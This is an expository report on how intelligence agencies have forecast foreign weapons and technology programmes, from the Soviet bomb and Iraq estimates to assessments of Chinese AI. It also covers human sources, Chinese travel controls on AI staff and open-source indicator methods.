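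The June 1947 report also contains the best forecast of the period. As a worst case, the analysts assumed that the Soviets had just reached the small pilot reactor stage and would continue at the American pace. The United States had taken 31 months from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first test, so they gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started up in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later.

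Steury criticises the analysts for basing their timetable on American experience, because this left out what the Soviets gained from spies, German scientists and knowing that a bomb could work. Yet the American timetable would have been right almost to the month if the analysts had known what date to start it from. Most of the error came from also assuming that a lack of uranium would make the Soviets much slower than the Americans.

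Steury suggests several reasons why the analysts trusted the geology. Many had worked as physicists or engineers on the American bomb project and may have been uncomfortable with softer evidence from informants. Their office was also busy with Berlin and the risk of war, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was about the Soviet bomb. It believed that spying on the American project had not helped the Soviets. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, estimates that it saved them a year or two. Allowing for that would have moved the most probable date to 1951 or 1952, so the spying explains at most about half of the error.

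An analyst who infers the limits of Chinese AI from the number of advanced chips China can buy is reasoning in a similar way. The inference will fail if China has a supply unknown to the analyst, or if its engineers find a way to do more with less advanced chips.

The United States quickly learned that it had misjudged when the Soviet Union would first test a nuclear weapon. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, describes an interim detection network that was running routinely by the spring of 1949. Analysts did not expect a test soon, but senior officials had wanted the network to guard against an "atomic Pearl Harbor". It detected the explosion within days.

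### Missiles, computers and Iraq

The next famous error was an overestimate. In August 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American agencies estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles deployed in the early 1960s, perhaps as soon as 1961. Politicians began to speak of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, after a year of photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites, the agencies put the current Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, still above the real number of about four.

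In 1958, analysts had very little direct evidence of Soviet missile deployment. They knew the Soviets had successfully tested a missile, and they estimated how many Soviet factories could make if the government gave the work priority. Soviet leaders boasted of mass production but built few of the first model, which was cumbersome, and waited for a better one. The estimate may have been a fair judgment of Soviet industrial capacity, but it was a very poor guide to how many missiles the government would choose to build.

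A less familiar alarm concerned Soviet computing. The main account is the historian Slava Gerovitch's essay *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). Cybernetics was a science of control and communication in animals and machines, proposed by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1948. Soviet scientists took it up after Stalin's death and proposed running the whole planned economy through a national network of computer centres. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

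The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat from Soviet cybernetics. Its head, John Ford, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials one evening in October 1962 when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Within days Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to the president, wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a radically new production technology run by self-teaching computers. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

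Gerovitch compares several of the CIA's later claims with what existed:

- In 1964 CIA analysts suggested that architects were already drawing up plans for the network's centre, on a chosen site in Moscow. The institute developing the system worked in a few rooms without a computer, and builders did not finish its own building until the mid-1970s.
- In 1965 they reported that regional computer centres would be connected by 1967. In 1967 the institute received its first computer, which was slow and unreliable, and installed it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two machines.
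- In 1966 they identified 350 computer centres that "might become nodes" in a national system. Few of these centres had more than one computer, and no network linked them.

The Soviet government never built the national computer network. Officials at every level saw that it would threaten their power, and they delayed the reform with reviews and reorganisations until it failed. Gerovitch thinks the CIA's analysts confused the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists with government policy. The scientists were campaigning for money and influence, so they had reason to describe their plans as if they were already under way. However, the CIA never took an official position on Soviet cybernetics, and its analysts hedged some of their claims with words such as "might".

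Outside experts were much less impressed. President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the American and Soviet efforts, and Wiesner assembled a panel. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet work on mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were already doing. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also took part, recalled that they dismissed the CIA's document as a "fairy story". He added that a finding of real danger would have brought American AI research all the money it could use. Their scepticism is more credible because it went against their interests.

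Twenty years later, a Japanese computer project alarmed many Western experts. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year effort to build "fifth generation" machines, which would use many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States. The US Defense Department soon began a large programme of its own, as did Britain and the European Community. The Japanese researchers built working parallel machines, but ordinary commercial computers had overtaken them by the time the project ended in 1992. The warning clearly overestimated Japan's prospects, but it was a public argument and not a formal estimate with dates and probabilities, so nobody can measure its error as they can for the Soviet bomb.

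In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing and expanding its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. They had moderate confidence that it would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. Their evidence included Iraqi purchases of aluminium tubes, satellite images of trucks at suspected chemical sites, and reports on biological weapons from an informant who turned out to be unreliable. After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The agencies were right only about the missiles, some of which exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

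The Iraq error partly grew out of an earlier one in the opposite direction. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much further along than American agencies had believed. Analysts who remembered this tended to take a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. But the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were meant for rockets. The estimate recorded these dissents, but its main judgments followed the majority.

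### Scoring forecasts in bulk

Famous failures help explain how errors arise, but they cannot show how often analysts are wrong. A bad surprise leads to an inquiry that makes the documents public, while a correct estimate of an ordinary foreign weapon usually stays unpublished. To find an error rate, a researcher has to collect forecasts regardless of how they turned out and score them all.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts had given each forecast a number from 0 to 10, where 9 meant a 90 percent chance. Two outside experts then determined whether the events had happened.

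Forecasts of this kind can be judged on calibration and discrimination. An analyst is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 75 of every 100 events given a 75 percent chance take place. If 40 percent of all the events happened, an analyst who answered "40 percent" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. A useful analyst also needs discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to those that will not.

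The Brier score measures both. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination reduced that figure by 0.182, and their imperfect calibration added 0.016. They were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

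The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they gave a 75 percent chance happened closer to 90 percent of the time. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was about 13 percentage points, and moving each forecast about one step towards certainty would have cut it to under 5. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated words like "likely" into numbers and scored 2,013 forecasts that used them. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

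These results are encouraging, but the first study left out about a third of the forecasts in the reports. Some had no number because the analyst had written only that something "could" or "might" happen, and others were worded too loosely to judge as true or false. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50 percent raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out does not explain the good result.

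A larger difficulty is that none of the questions were about technology. Typical questions were whether a country would start a war within six months or whether an alliance would grow stronger, and most were settled within about a year. An analyst who has followed a region for years can learn from many similar cases, but one judging when a Chinese company will match the best American model has few, and the company may be hiding the relevant facts.

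Vague wording can mislead the readers of intelligence reports, and it makes the reports hard to score for accuracy. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had a "fair chance", which he took as encouragement. One study asked readers to estimate the probabilities implied by American intelligence reports, in order to compare the reports with a prediction market among intelligence staff. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that the readers' answers closely followed their own opinions. The scores may therefore reflect those opinions more than the content of the reports.

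The most relevant study of technology forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. It examines 81 predictions for around 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for how far it had come true. They counted a technology as real if anyone in a developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or begun to use one.

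The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. An earlier study that Kott and Perconti cite found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Its author suggested that steady trends in the power and cost of computers had made developments easier to predict. AI has similar steady trends, so forecasts of its general direction may also be accurate.

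The scoring was generous, though. The judges counted a prediction as correct if the technology existed in any advanced country, even if it had arrived much earlier than expected. Under those rules, a 1948 forecast that atomic bombs would exist by 1953 would have been correct when it was made, because the United States already had them. Kott and Perconti also dropped the forecasters' caveats and left out predictions too vague to judge. They did not try to count technologies that appeared but that nobody had predicted, which they consider a more serious limitation. An agency trying to avoid surprise would care most about those technologies.

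Timing appears to be much harder to get right. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if its error was within 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. By this standard, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones did. The CIA's forecast of July 1948 was for five years ahead, so Fye's rule would have allowed an error of a year and a half, and it missed by more than twice that. Given Fye's results, the CIA's failure to get the date right looks fairly ordinary.

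### The Annual Threat Assessments on Chinese AI

US intelligence agencies publish one regular judgment on Chinese AI, in their Annual Threat Assessment to Congress. The 2024 edition is dated 5 February (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2024). A passage reproduced in the University of South Florida's *US Threat Assessment* (2024) lists AI among the technologies China was prioritising to become a world power in science. AIP's *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* adds that the agencies warned of a possible Chinese technological lead. Haines told senators when presenting the assessment that President Xi was counting on AI and other technologies for growth but was increasingly worried about American interference (*DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat*, 2024).

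In the next, more detailed edition, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030 (ODNI, 2025). It said that Chinese generative AI was booming and that Chinese companies were world leaders in voice and image recognition and in mass surveillance. It thought the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and support cyberattacks. It also made several judgments about Chinese chips. The passage on AI named no company or model, although DeepSeek's R1 had surprised Washington two months earlier.

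In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor to the United States in AI. It repeated China's 2030 aim without the words "almost certainly", and said China was using its talent, data and government funding to spread the use of AI at home and abroad. The AI section no longer included the earlier judgments about Chinese chip production or the military's plans for language models.

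A statement can be scored only if people who disagree about China would still agree on whether it had come true. Few of these meet that test:

| Statement | Edition | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| China will add more capacity for older types of chip than the rest of the world combined through 2028 | 2025 | Yes, once the figures for 2028 are in |
| Technology sectors may make up as much as 23 percent of China's economy by 2026 | 2025 | Hardly: any lower figure also fits, and the source is "some forecasts" |
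| China will face challenges in making advanced 7-nanometre chips in high quality and volume without the newest machines | 2025 | Not without agreed figures for quality and volume |
| China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 | 2025, 2026 | No: a country can fail to reach a goal that it really had |
| China is the most capable competitor in AI | 2026 | Yes, against test results, but it describes the present and few would dispute it |

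The clearest forecast in the table concerns older chips, which go into cars and appliances and matter little for frontier AI. The statement about 2030 has a date but adds little, because the Chinese government had announced a similar goal in 2017. The AI passages in the 2025 and 2026 editions give neither a capability lag (the time by which Chinese models trail American ones) nor a probability that the lag will close by some date.

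A scorable forecast might give a 30 percent chance that, within a year, a Chinese company will release a model that matches the best American one on a named set of tests. One such forecast would prove little, since events with a 30 percent chance often happen. After several dozen, Congress could begin to tell whether the agencies were well calibrated about Chinese AI, as Mandel and Barnes could for the Canadians. The agencies may already make forecasts like this in secret. The published assessments are summaries, and the 2026 edition offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

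## Human sources inside and around AI programmes

Human sources can report on parts of an AI programme that leave little trace in documents or satellite images. An engineer at a Chinese company may know how an unreleased model scores on internal tests, or that a training run failed. A manager may know when the company plans to release a model and what it will hold back. Someone in finance may know about chips the company rents abroad through another firm. Sources can also describe what officials have told a company to do, and why its managers think they are doing it.

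Most insiders know about only part of a programme. An engineer who prepares training data may never see the test results, and few employees hear what officials say to the chief executive. A manager who says the next model will match the best American one is making a forecast, which may be wrong even if it is sincere.

### What each kind of source is placed to know

| Source | Well placed to know | Usual weakness |
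|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent, who works in or near the programme and secretly reports to a foreign service | Current results, plans and orders | May know one team's work only, may invent material to stay useful, or may be working for the other side |
| Defector or émigré, who has left the country | How the programme is organised, who matters in it, and its past decisions | Knowledge goes out of date after departure |
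| Whistleblower, who discloses something he or she thinks wrong | One practice in detail, sometimes with documents | Says little about matters that caused no alarm |
| Supplier or investor | Orders for chips and power, budgets, and promised products | Sees what a company buys but not what it achieves, and may hear a sales pitch |
| Researcher met at a conference | Methods, opinions of rival laboratories, and the mood in the field | Keeps quiet about unreleased work, or repeats rumours |

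An agency can put new questions to an agent who is still in place, which matters for early warning because an AI company's plans change within months. A defector can explain more in a week of interviews than an agent can in a year of short messages, but only about the period before the defector left.

People outside a programme can matter as much as its staff. *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, by Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, describes a memo that circulated in the Trump administration in the spring of 2026. The memo cited intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a Chinese businesswoman close to the head of Nvidia, the American chip company, to learn about American AI chips and perhaps to influence the company to favour selling its best ones to China. Nvidia and the Chinese government deny wrongdoing. *CIA chief broadly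 confirms Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence*, by Barnes and Haberman, treats remarks by the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, in December 2026 as confirmation, though he answered the direct question about her in general terms. The underlying intelligence is still classified, so outsiders cannot judge how good it is.

### Pasechnik and Curveball

Two cases from biological weapons intelligence show what makes a human source on a secret technical programme reliable. In each, a man with scientific training sought refuge in a European country and described hidden work on germ weapons, but only one was right, and the other had made his story up.

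Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Leningrad institute that was part of Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. He defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to France. He told his British interviewers that Biopreparat was hiding a very large biological weapons programme, which a 1972 treaty banned, and that its scientists were developing antibiotic-resistant plague. Western agencies had suspected illegal work since at least 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but they had badly underestimated its scale.

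The American and British governments used his account to press the Soviet leadership, which let a joint team visit four sites in January 1991. The visitors saw equipment that was hard to explain as medical research, but their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, reached the United States and independently confirmed the main points of the account.

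"Curveball" was the codename of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who arrived in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories mounted on trucks, that he had worked on them, and that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 people. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of his claims. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the biological weapons judgments in the 2002 Iraq estimate rested almost entirely on him. After the invasion, American investigators found no such factories. They also learned that he had lost his job in 1995 and had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein.

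The two men had similar motives. Both wanted asylum and opposed the government they had left, so an analyst who distrusted every source with a personal interest would have rejected Pasechnik too.

Access to the source made more difference. Pasechnik's interviewers could question him for as long as they liked, and because he ran an institute, they could check that he held the job. The German service would not let American officers interview Curveball, and the one American official who met him before the war came away with doubts. Analysts in Washington were reading translated summaries of his interviews, and nobody had confirmed his employment.

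The corroboration for Curveball was also poor. Analysts counted an Iraqi defector as a supporting source, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled that defector a fabricator in May 2002. Satellite images of the site Curveball described showed a wall across the path the trucks would have taken, and analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception. Pasechnik's claims, by contrast, led to inspections that could have proved him wrong.

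Even so, Pasechnik's information, though excellent evidence for a technology assessment, came very late as a warning, about 15 years after Biopreparat began its work.

An agency could test a source in an AI company more quickly. If the source says that a model will appear in March with a certain score on a known test, the release will soon confirm or refute that. Several correct reports would be a good reason to believe the source about a failed training run that never becomes public. They would be a weaker reason to believe a claim about the Chinese leadership's intentions, because an engineer who knows about next month's product may have no access to officials. The agency would also have to check that the source was not just repeating industry gossip, which is often accurate about release dates.

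### American sources in China

Until 2010 the CIA was receiving high-quality information about the Chinese government from sources inside the country. The information then began to dwindle, and early in 2011 the sources started to disappear. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that China killed or imprisoned as many as 20 of them by 2012, killing at least a dozen. The newspaper interviewed ten current and former American officials, who compared the losses with those caused by the worst Soviet moles in American intelligence.

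Investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a traitor inside the CIA, some thought China had broken into the agency's covert communication system, and others blamed careless work. In January 2018 the Justice Department announced the arrest of a former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee. Goldman's *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* describes him as the man at the centre of the mole hunt. Lee later pleaded guilty to conspiring to give defence secrets to China, but the public case did not establish that he had exposed the network. The Washington Times (2023) reported that by July 2023 officials attributed the losses to a betrayal combined with a communications failure.

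There is no public evidence that any of the lost sources worked on AI. They reported on the government, so their loss probably matters more for questions about state direction and intent.

Since then CIA leaders have made a series of statements about rebuilding:

- In July 2023 the director, William Burns, said "we've made progress" when a moderator at Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with William Burns* (2023) asked whether the agency had rebuilt.
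- In January 2024 he wrote that the share of the CIA's budget devoted to China had more than doubled in two years, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.
- In May 2025 the deputy director, Michael Ellis, named China as the top priority, and in particular helping American companies keep their lead in AI, chips and other technologies, in Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025).
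- In February 2026 an unnamed CIA official said that Chinese-language recruitment videos had produced new sources inside the country, according to Cohen (2026), in *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video*. The latest video was aimed at military officers, but its text also appealed to people in science and advanced technology, as AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026) notes.
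- In April 2026 Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, in a speech covered by Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

Ellis went further on 8 September 2026, telling a conference in Washington that much of the relevant information is now in the private sector and that the CIA was taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. He also called Chinese companies legitimate targets for espionage in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, a Romanian account of the speech, describes this as a subtle departure from earlier policy. Previous administrations tried to separate spying for national defence from spying for commercial gain, though American officials had long admitted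 in private that the line was hard to draw. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to engage in economic espionage.

These statements are good evidence of priorities but weak evidence of results. CIA leaders want money from Congress and want potential sources to believe that contacting the agency is safe and worthwhile. The Chinese authorities have the opposite interest. China's security ministry says that the CIA's networks in the country have suffered a "fatal blow", according to *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times. Neither government has published figures that would let anyone check its claims.

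The doubling of technology reporting is the most specific of the CIA's claims, but it is hard to interpret. Ellis was speaking of the number of reports, which does not measure their usefulness. The Army's files of the 1930s, for example, held thousands of attaché reports that went unread. The CIA's technology reports cover cloud computing, cybersecurity and infrastructure as well as AI, and not all of the agency's information comes from people. The figure could therefore be accurate even if the agency had no source in any Chinese AI laboratory. Whether it has one is classified, as are the number of new sources, their positions, and how often they have been right.

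### Chinese countermeasures

Chinese counter-intelligence makes it harder for foreigners to meet people with useful knowledge. In December 2023 *The Japan Times* carried a *New York Times* report based on internal memos of meetings between Chinese intelligence officers and technology contractors. The officers complained that the cameras following foreign diplomats, military officers and spies in Beijing's embassy district were inadequate. They asked for an AI program that would instantly compile a file on anyone of interest from number plates, phone data and contacts. The memos record what the officers wanted but don't prove that the finished system worked.

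China also widened its Counter-Espionage Law in July 2023. The law had centred on state secrets and intelligence, but now also covers other documents, data and materials that concern national security and interests. It does not define that phrase closely, so a Chinese engineer or consultant cannot be sure that an ordinary conversation about chip supplies is safe. After Ellis's September speech, the Ministry of Commerce cited the law as one of the means China would use to punish spying on its companies, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026).

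Travel restrictions have grown quickly. The Decoder relayed insiders' accounts that DeepSeek employees who work on AI models have had to surrender their passports, though it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Straits Times version of the report, adds that officials choose people by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer.

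New Chinese rules on investment abroad, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict sending technical staff across borders (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). Exit rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) says that the power covers engineers, founders and specialists. At the end of September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave, even for short trips. Only two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about this requirement (InternetUA, 2026, *Побоюються витоку технологій.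 Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*).

The regulations are public, but the list of restricted people is not. Accounts of how officials apply the limits have appeared in English, Chinese and Ukrainian, but most repeat Bloomberg and its anonymous sources. Those accounts should count as a single report of the limits on families, not as several confirmations.

Such limits affect almost every kind of source. Fewer senior Chinese researchers will attend conferences abroad. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may have to emigrate earlier in their careers, in which case émigrés will know less about the most advanced work. The Decoder reports that officials in DeepSeek's home province screen potential investors before they can meet the company's managers. A possible defector has to think about relatives who cannot leave. The controls may also anger some of the people they restrict,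 and resentment has often led people to spy, but nobody outside the agencies concerned can say whether that is happening.

A foreign analyst can take the limits as a sign that the Chinese government considers these people valuable, but they are weak evidence of a particular breakthrough, because a government would impose the same controls if it feared losing staff to American companies or was angry about a foreign takeover. Bloomberg linked the mood in Beijing to Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

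### Would a secret AI project leak?

If human sources are this hard to reach, a government might hope that a large secret project would be hard to hide. Two works with a shared author cover what a verification system could detect after countries had agreed to stop developing superintelligent AI. Both are associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants an international halt to that development.

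Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI research appears harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. The best evidence is a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic improvements used in the models Llama 3 (from Meta) and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A cluster that small could sit in an ordinary office, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find all such clusters.

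That figure is the cost of developing single ideas, and a frontier model combines many. Scher also points out that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A team that wanted to push the frontier would therefore need larger experiments, which are easier to notice. The number of people who can do this work is limited, plausibly to thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, so an intelligence service could in principle watch many of them.

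The more people a frontier AI project involves, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Somebody has to buy, install and run these, and others have to design the training and test the model. The paper proposes to find hidden chips and forbidden research partly through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

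The chance that at least one member of a project will tell a foreign government about it depends strongly on the project's size. Suppose each member has the same small probability *p* of doing so in a given year, and that they decide independently. With *n* members, the chance of at least one disclosure that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.5 percent for a team of 50, 10 percent for 1,000 people and 63 percent for 10,000. Nobody knows the value of *p* for a Chinese laboratory, and it would vary greatly with the penalties for talking and the opportunity to travel.

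History suggests that *p* can be very low. Biopreparat and its partners employed tens of thousands of people, most of whom could not travel abroad, yet as far as the public record shows, the West had no source with a broad view of the programme until Pasechnik. Even when a programme leaks, the leak warns only a government that receives it and believes it. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people, and Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed information about it to the Soviet Union, but Germany and Japan learned little of value.

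Information leaks more freely from American AI companies, often to journalists. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a possible breakthrough called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Other journalists disputed that the board had received such a letter. OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that grew out of this work, in September 2024. A foreign reader of the report therefore had about ten months' notice that something was under way, but could not have told from it how capable the product would be.

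The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would make leaks more likely. Secret development would be a crime, and they suggest rewards for whistleblowers and asylum that extends to their families. Today, however, an engineer at a Chinese company who builds a powerful unreleased model is doing legal and perhaps patriotic work, and would commit a crime by telling a foreigner about it. China's limits on family travel also weaken the offer of asylum.

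The two arguments apply to different stages of work, so they conflict less than they seem to. A dozen people with a promising training method could probably keep it secret from foreign governments for a long time. The existence of a project that used tens of thousands of chips would be more likely to leak, and imagery or power data might also reveal it, but a foreign government could still not know what the model can do. Automation would make secrecy easier in both cases. If AI systems take over most of the research, as Scher expects they may, a company will need fewer people who understand the whole project, so fewer people could reveal it.

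## Papers, patents, tenders and news

A Chinese engineer who would never talk to a foreign official may still publish papers, file patents and speak at conferences. Her employer advertises for staff, and the Chinese army posts notices of what it wants to buy. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who managed the collection of such material for the CIA before they moved to CSET, have written much of the public literature on how to use it. Hannas and Chang (2023) report in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* that specialists in China and the United States credit open sources with 85 percent of intelligence on science and technology. That figure is a rule of thumb, since there is no agreed unit for counting intelligence.

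### From a question to a finding

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed public account of the method in *China's Advanced AI Research*. They set out to identify who in China was taking what steps towards "general AI", which they defined as broadly capable software that can work on its own in unfamiliar situations. Their search went beyond machine learning, since their definition also included computing modelled on the brain and devices that connect brains to computers.

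They then listed about 30 general indicators of progress, among them bigger budgets, new buildings, concentrations of chips, hiring from abroad and the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research. An indicator's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the event if the suspected project exists divided by the probability of seeing it if the project does not exist. Multiplying the prior odds that the project exists by this ratio gives the new odds.

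Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an institute has a large hidden project, and the institute then holds a seminar on general AI. If 90 percent of institutes with such a project would hold one, and 80 percent of those without, the estimate rises only to 11 percent. If several of the institute's leading researchers instead stop publishing at once, which happens at 30 percent of institutes with a project and 3 percent of those without, the estimate rises from 10 to 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why some entries on CSET's list, such as "hardware advances (in general)", can contribute very little.

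The next step is to collect material in the original language. Hannas and colleagues think nobody can follow Chinese science without Chinese sources, and even a simple search takes some knowledge of the language. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates as "general artificial intelligence", so a search for the English abbreviation will miss many documents. In their own list of bilingual keywords, Hannas and colleagues mistranslate "architecture search", a technique in which software designs neural networks, by using the Chinese word for the architecture of buildings. A search for the resulting Chinese phrase would miss most of the relevant papers.

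Analysts also have to work out which names belong to the same person. The neuroscientist Pu Muming also publishes as Muming Poo, and the AI researcher Zhu Songchun was known as Song-Chun Zhu during his years in California. A database that lists these names as four people will misrepresent who works with whom. Once the names are matched correctly, analysts can use links between authors, employers and funders to identify a group that no single document describes.

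To filter material, CSET planned to run regular searches for 100 to 200 keywords in its own database, a large collection of scholarly papers, the news and the internet. Software would remove duplicates and raise alerts, and people would decide which alerts mattered. An analyst still has to check a finding against a source with different interests, for instance by comparing a company's announcement with its chip purchases or with a test of its model.

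### CSET's indicator board

The study listed ten institutions for each of its three fields, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation appears twice. The machine-learning list included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which planned to employ 1,000 researchers.

Two-thirds of the entries were therefore in fields that have contributed little to the frontier models released since. Hannas and colleagues chose this breadth to avoid assuming that China would take the American route, the kind of mirror imaging that had misled the attachés in Tokyo. But a long list is hard for a small staff to cover, and any fixed list soon goes out of date. This one could not have included DeepSeek, which was founded a year later.

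The list was meant to supply a "watchboard" that would alert analysts to new developments. CSET built a prototype and published two test cases, calling one a success and the other a failure.

CSET's searches in 2021 succeeded with Xiamen University. An international survey of general AI projects had dropped the university in 2017, after a project to build an artificial brain ended there in 2011. The searches found a new AI institute with many permanent posts, professors who spoke of general AI as a goal, and papers co-written with known developers, including 93 with Tencent and 46 with Huawei. Yet CSET conceded that it had not found a "hot" research programme. The searches showed that people at Xiamen were interested in general AI and had good connections, but not that they had achieved anything.

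In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a general AI platform in Wuhan, and CSET's team missed the news. One clue was that three Wuhan institutions were among the 20 that published the most AI papers in Chinese journals, but the team did not compile that ranking until mid-2021. It already had another clue in the data on government grants for research on AI and the brain that it compiled in 2020. Those grants averaged about $118,000 in 2018, but two grants to scientists in Wuhan were worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, and the team left them out of the totals as outliers.

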